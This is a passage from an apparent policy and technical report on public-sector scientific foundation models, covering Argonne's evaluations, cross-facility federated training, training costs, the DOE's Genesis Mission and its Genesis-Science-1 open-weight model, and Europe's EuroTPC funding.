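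The account by Coles and colleagues is evidence that a public centre can complete such a run, but it gives no benchmark scores to show how good the model is. They conclude that stability and performance depended more on how all the layers of hardware and software worked together than on the model's design. That experience should help with the next model, and other centres can use much of it.

### Evaluation and access at Argonne

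Argonne's work around AuroraGPT may turn out to be more useful than the model itself. The four kinds of test that Franck Cappello described in his talk come from *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Argonne with contributors from several universities and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The tests are meant to cover every stage of research, from posing a question to writing up the findings.

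The simplest tests quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models score too well for the test to tell them apart. For one test, published in July 2024, researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 multiple-choice questions from 885 review articles in astronomy, and checked 200 of the questions by hand. By September 2025, Thakur thought this test was probably saturated.

Argonne's method of observing researchers on a large scale is harder to exhaust as a test of models. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine DOE laboratories spent a day trying models on more than 2,800 problems of their own and assessed over 15,000 responses. All the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one aim was to help such companies improve them. The method is valuable whoever builds the model, but so far it seems to have produced more information about commercial models than about AuroraGPT.

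By September 2025 Argonne's inference service offered about 30 models and had handled 8.7 million requests, generating over 10 billion tokens. A single node running at the top rate Thakur gave would generate that much text in about 33 days, so serving open models to scientists on this scale takes little compute compared with training one.

At first, only Argonne's staff and the users of its computing facility could use the service. Researchers at eight other DOE laboratories now can too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*. The service mostly offers other developers' open-weight models, so it supports the case for adapting such models as much as the case for building new ones.

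### Training across several supercomputers

If one machine is too busy, laboratories might share the work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, using Aurora, Polaris, Frontier and Perlmutter, four DOE machines with chips from three manufacturers. The team, from Argonne and the University of Chicago, gave each machine a different kind of chemistry problem. Each machine trained its own copy of the model for about 40 minutes, then sent it to a central server, which combined the four copies and sent the result back.

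After eight rounds on more than 1,700 GPUs, the combined model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37. It did better than any single site's copy, and no training data left its site. But the team was fine-tuning Llama 2, an already trained model with 7 billion parameters, and had reserved all four machines for the same hours. In smaller trials without reservations, the jobs waited in each site's ordinary queue.

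*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Sandia, Oak Ridge, Argonne and elsewhere, describes how the three US nuclear weapons laboratories continued pretraining Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on recent scientific preprints. The laboratories have since used the system on proprietary data that could not leave its site. This helps with the secrecy problem that the National Academies raised, but the shared weights can still leak some of the data, and nobody has measured how much leaks at this scale.

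Neither trial shows that laboratories can pool their machines to train a much larger model. Each site has to hold and train a complete copy, and the sites must keep exchanging their weights. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, every site would have to send 2 terabytes in every round. Kotevska and colleagues call this impractical and suggest exchanging small sets of changes instead. They have proposed a TPC working group on such problems, which suits the consortium's role as a venue.

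### Money, staff and machine time

A single training run costs far less than either sum in the National Academies' spending comparison, which sets a company's entire backing for AI against the price of Frontier and Aurora, two computers that the DOE already owns. Marin's run needed 768 Nvidia chips for about 80 days, or roughly 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. The comparison therefore doesn't show that public laboratories can't afford to take part.

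Marin began at Stanford, a TPC member, but it is not a public laboratory's project. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that received the computing as a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. According to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), the run finished on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks early. Dial, who led the design, wrote that the speed the chips would reach in practice influenced it most.

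Ten people worked on Marin full-time. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), one of the founders recalls that an earlier 32-billion-parameter model had only one full-time employee, who could not keep up when the training became unstable. The larger team spent a year building tools and practising on smaller models, and two of those practice runs ended within 1% of the predicted error. Ten people is a small team for a national laboratory, but keeping them together for years may be harder, given what companies pay.

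Pretraining is also only part of the work. In the team's own tests, Marin's previous model, Snowball, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, explains that reinforcement learning has very little good public data and that the open software for it is immature. The Swiss engineers had similar trouble with the software. The arithmetic leaves out both problems, and a faster supercomputer would not solve them.

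How much this gap matters depends on what the model is for. As Dial argues, a model meant to be people's first choice is worth little unless it is among the best, while one meant to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality falls. A fully open scientific model could therefore fall somewhat short of the best and still be useful if scientists use it to study how models learn or to trace answers to their sources, but it would have to be among the best to replace commercial models in daily work.

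Machine time is probably the tightest limit for public laboratories, because many people share their computers. Hatanpää and colleagues wanted to train a 13-billion-parameter version of AERIS, but expected it to take about a week on an exascale machine, or 1.5 million node-hours. They wrote that this "poses practical challenges", even though most of them work at the laboratory that owns Aurora. The trillion-parameter mixture of experts would also take about a week at their record speed, and nearly three weeks at a third of that speed. Some centres would agree to that for an important project. The dense model would take four and a half months even at the record speed, and Aurora could do almost nothing else during that time.

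## What governments have adopted

Governments own the supercomputers that public laboratories would need, so a long training run depends on policy as well as engineering. US policy has moved closer to the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC)'s position on open weights, but further from its position on public training. The Department of Energy is sponsoring an open-weight model for science, but a private company is training it. The European Union funds Europeans' participation in TPC, but that funding does not pay for a model.

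### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's 2024 plan, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), was closer to what TPC's founders had in mind. According to *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department and its 17 laboratories would prepare their scientific data for AI, build energy-efficient AI supercomputers and develop foundation models for the laboratories' 40,000 scientists.

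Two months before the roadmap came out, Stevens (2024), in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, argued that private companies alone would not meet the DOE's needs in science and national security. He also thought the government needed experts independent of the industry it might regulate. Under his plan, the laboratories would train three models for particular fields in fiscal year 2026 and twelve in 2030. They would also prepare 1,000 trillion tokens of data over five years, about 67 times what he believed GPT-4 had learned from. The work would need some 2,000 full-time staff. He wanted separate machines for AI so that training would not take time away from the scientists who already shared the DOE's largest computers.

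In an updated talk that September, *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* (2024), Stevens noted that Senators Manchin and Murkowski had introduced a bill for $12 billion over five years. But FASST still had no funding in November 2024, according to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. The Genesis Mission later replaced FASST.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order kept the aim of training scientific foundation models on the laboratories' supercomputers, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. For general reasoning, though, the Department of Energy turned to companies. Its *Genesis Mission Models Team* fact sheet describes agents built on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", while the laboratories adapt and train specialised models for fields such as materials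 and biology. This arrangement is closer to the Foundation for American Innovation's advice than to a single giant model with science included in its training from the start.

In December 2025 the DOE awarded Argonne $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* describes ModCon as the cornerstone of the Genesis Mission's work on models and data. Stevens directs ModCon, and all 17 DOE national laboratories take part. Its core teams prepare data, set standards, evaluate models, arrange partnerships and build shared software for agents. They took their early requirements from 16 model teams working on subjects from nuclear fusion to the power grid. The deliverables listed in the Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026)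 do not include a large general-purpose model.

ModCon is a DOE programme, separate from TPC, which still has members around the world and held its own conference six months after the award. The two are easy to confuse, and Lockwood wondered whether ModCon was TPC under a new name.

### Genesis-Science-1

The U.S. Department of Energy announced its Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026. It had already presented the first model, Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), with the American company Arcee on 22 July. In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee promised a "trillion-parameter-class" language model based on the next generation of its Trinity models. The largest Trinity model at the time was a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. Arcee did not say how many of GS1's parameters would be active for each token or how many tokens it would be trained on, so the rule of 6 can't be used to estimate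 its training compute, even roughly.

Arcee AI secures the computing, curates the training data, and pretrains and post-trains the model, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The DOE's laboratories supply scientific material, define realistic research tasks, design the evaluations, and check the results.

Much of the training is meant to take place in "workbenches", which reproduce the untidy conditions of scientific computing. A workbench might contain an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting logs, like those a researcher might inherit. The model would have to decide which result to trust, what to run next and when to start again. To succeed, it would have to carry the work from a plan to a final report, recover from tool failures and leave a record that another researcher could inspect.

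The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes a model that would use approved tools in isolated environments, within a system that would record its prompts, tool calls, code changes and data. People would still approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computers.

#### How outsiders contribute

Argonne hosts a website where universities, laboratories, companies and non-profits can offer material through two tracks. The first takes text, code and other collections suitable for pretraining or the stages just after it. The second, for later training and testing, takes worked examples, research environments, and test questions that the developers keep out of training.

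Applicants first send only a description of their material. They explain its scientific value, say what is ready, name experts who can help and propose terms of use. Reviewers then consider scientific fit, rights and handling, whether experts and evaluations are ready, and technical integration, in that order, before the final selection for the programme. Contributors keep ownership of their material. Those selected get early access to evaluate the system and are credited in its technical report.

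The first deadlines were tight. Arcee first gave a deadline of 6 August for pretraining data, and the U.S. Department of Energy later gave 14 August. Delivery was due two weeks after that. Applications for the second track closed on 25 August, and delivery was due on 14 September. The department expected further rounds every three months.

Arcee hoped to release GS1 before the end of 2026, about four months after the first delivery date. In that time it would have to finish training the model, test it and prepare it for release. Marin's smaller model took around 80 days to pretrain. Outside scientific data may therefore have had little influence on GS1's pretraining, though it could matter more in later stages. If so, GS1 would be a weak test of the idea that scientific data should go into a large model from the beginning.

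#### What Arcee will release

The planned GS1 release will consist of the model's weights, a technical report, and public workbench and demonstration material, but not the training data. The DOE asks for models with "transparent provenance", but a developer could meet that by describing its sources without publishing them, and some contributors may set terms that rule out publication. Unless the plans change, GS1 will be an open-weight model rather than a fully open one like Ai2's OLMo.

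The DOE's own material must pass the department's release review before Arcee can use it. The review reduces the risk that public weights will leak secrets, but it also keeps some of the laboratories' most distinctive data out of the model.

In September 2026, the project's website still described GS1 in the future tense. It is unclear whether Arcee had released it by early December.

### Which parts of the case GS1 adopts

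The DOE's reasoning on local control is almost the same as that of TPC's supporters. The DOE wants laboratories to run a model on their own systems, keep one version for years and adapt it to their field without depending permanently on a company's online service. Having GS1's weights would let them do this.

They would also help with reproducibility. Unlike users of Google's AI co-scientist, a laboratory would have both the record of a run and the model itself. It could repeat research done with GS1, but not GS1's training.

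Under the plan, the DOE has assigned GS1's training to Arcee instead of adopting public pretraining. Arcee is using its own computers, and most of the practical experience of a very large run will stay with its engineers. For TPC, the lack of public pretraining is a serious omission, since open weights alone don't give laboratories the skill to train the next model. Argonne is due to get two large AI machines, Solstice and Equinox, with 100,000 GPUs according to *Decoding the Genesis Mission*, the announcement of a talk by Stevens. The DOE could train a later model there.

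GS1 is also a national project. The DOE wants more American open-weight models, and Arcee argues that an institution doing sensitive work should care which country's laws apply to a model's maker. TPC's founders, by contrast, wanted laboratories in many countries to share the work. ModCon's mission mentions international partners, so the DOE has not ruled this out, but its partnership team must also ensure that collaborations advance US research and economic security.

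### The argument over money

The executive order committed no funds to Genesis, and critics say the DOE has funded it at the expense of other science. Lockwood believes that the $293 million the department offered in March 2026 came from other programme offices' research budgets, and that those offices then had to compete to get it back.

There is better evidence that the department relabelled some existing work. Zhang reported that a $320 million package of awards in December 2025, including ModCon, appeared to mix new projects with ones already planned, since the DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024. But some of the money was new. A law passed in July 2025 had added $150 million for scientific AI models, mainly to clean and prepare data, and the chair of the House Science Committee said the law helped pay for the awards.

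Critics also complain that Genesis cannot make up for cuts elsewhere. At a hearing that December, Representative Deborah Ross pointed to terminated grants, dismissed scientists and a proposed 7% cut to the DOE's Office of Science. Critics were still making the same argument six months later, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), an interview published on 20 November, Genesis director Darío Gil disputed the reports that his office was diverting research funds. Three days later, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) quoted him as saying that the mission was "limited by funding". Both statements can be true, but wanting more money does not show where the current money came from. Settling the dispute would require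 comparing each office's budget before and after Genesis began.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, about a fifth of the yearly average in the $12 billion bill of 2024. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. The mission will therefore probably keep relying heavily on commercial suppliers, whatever happens with GS1.

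### Europe pays for a seat at the table

In March 2025 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited proposals for a project to take part in TPC. EuroHPC JU's *International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the winner to establish EU-level representation in TPC's governance and contribute to the EU's sovereignty. A copy of the call on DevelopmentAid also gives as a reason that Europeans should not be "just followers" in TPC.

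EuroHPC planned to fund one proposal and chose EuroTPC. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads the project with CINECA in Italy, CSC in Finland, Neovia Innovation in France and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany. It runs from 1 May 2026 to 30 April 2029 with a budget of €1,498,875, all from the EU, according to EuroHPC JU's *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe’s Role in AI for Science* (2026).

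The project's budget is about €500,000 a year for five partners. CORDIS lists four work packages: management, support for TPC's governance and research, events, and dissemination. None of them involves training a model, and the whole budget would cover less than a third of the estimated $6 million cost of Marin's training run.

The partners will set up a European office for TPC, bring companies and early-career researchers into its working groups, and appoint advisory boards from Europe's supercomputing centres. CSC leads the work on representation. The partners must also write a European roadmap with milestones, investment needs and policy measures. The EU has so far paid only for the planning, though the roadmap could lead to a much larger commitment.

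In its description of EuroTPC, EuroHPC JU refers to open models "including all the data, evaluation and infrastructure around them", which is more openness than Arcee has promised for GS1. So the EU has endorsed more of TPC's case than the United States has, though it is paying for much less of the work.

### Whether TPC caused any of this

| Policy | Official mention of TPC | People or institutions in common |
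|---|---|---|
| FASST, July 2024 | None in the DOE's announcement | Stevens argued for the plan |
| ModCon, December 2025 | None in its presentation of May 2026 | Stevens directs it; Ian Foster, Franck Cappello and Neeraj Kumar have leading roles |
| Genesis Open Models Initiative, August 2026 | None in the DOE's announcement | Argonne hosts the contribution website |
| EuroTPC, May 2026 | Named in the call and the project's aims | The Barcelona centre co-founded TPC and leads EuroTPC |

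The link is clear in Europe, since EuroTPC would not exist without TPC. CORDIS's *International Collaboration on AI Factories and HPC-AI* repeats the founders' phrase "trustworthy and reliable generative AI models". But the EU already had its own strategy for AI and supercomputing, and one purpose of the grant is to align TPC's agenda with that strategy, so influence was meant to run in both directions.

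The American evidence is mostly about people. Stevens helped to found TPC, campaigned for FASST and now runs ModCon. The organisers of his talk called him "a key architect" of Genesis in their announcement, though organisers tend to praise their speakers. In his FASST slides, he also called for AI with "reproducible behavior and results", a phrase he reused from TPC's early kickoff slides. He may well have carried ideas from the consortium into government, but he could equally have brought them to both from Argonne.

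The DOE's interest in AI for science predates TPC. A DOE advisory committee recommended a major programme in the field in 2020, and foundation models were one of six themes at the department's workshops in 2022. On 30 October 2023, the president ordered the DOE to work with partners, including international ones, on foundation models for science. TPC's founders announced the consortium eleven days later. It seems more likely that this planning led to both TPC and the later programmes than that TPC led to the programmes.

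Gil gave a keynote on Genesis at TPC26, and Stevens was also due to speak about the mission there, according to Argonne National Laboratory (2026). Gil's appearance shows that the DOE's leadership knew of TPC and thought its members worth addressing. But Genesis was already six months old, so the keynote is not evidence that TPC influenced its creation.

Competition with China may explain the choice of open weights better than TPC does. Arcee praised Chinese developers for continuing to publish strong models and complained that few capable ones came from the United States. The DOE likewise says it wants to increase the American supply. Those motives would have given the DOE a reason to sponsor GS1 even without TPC.
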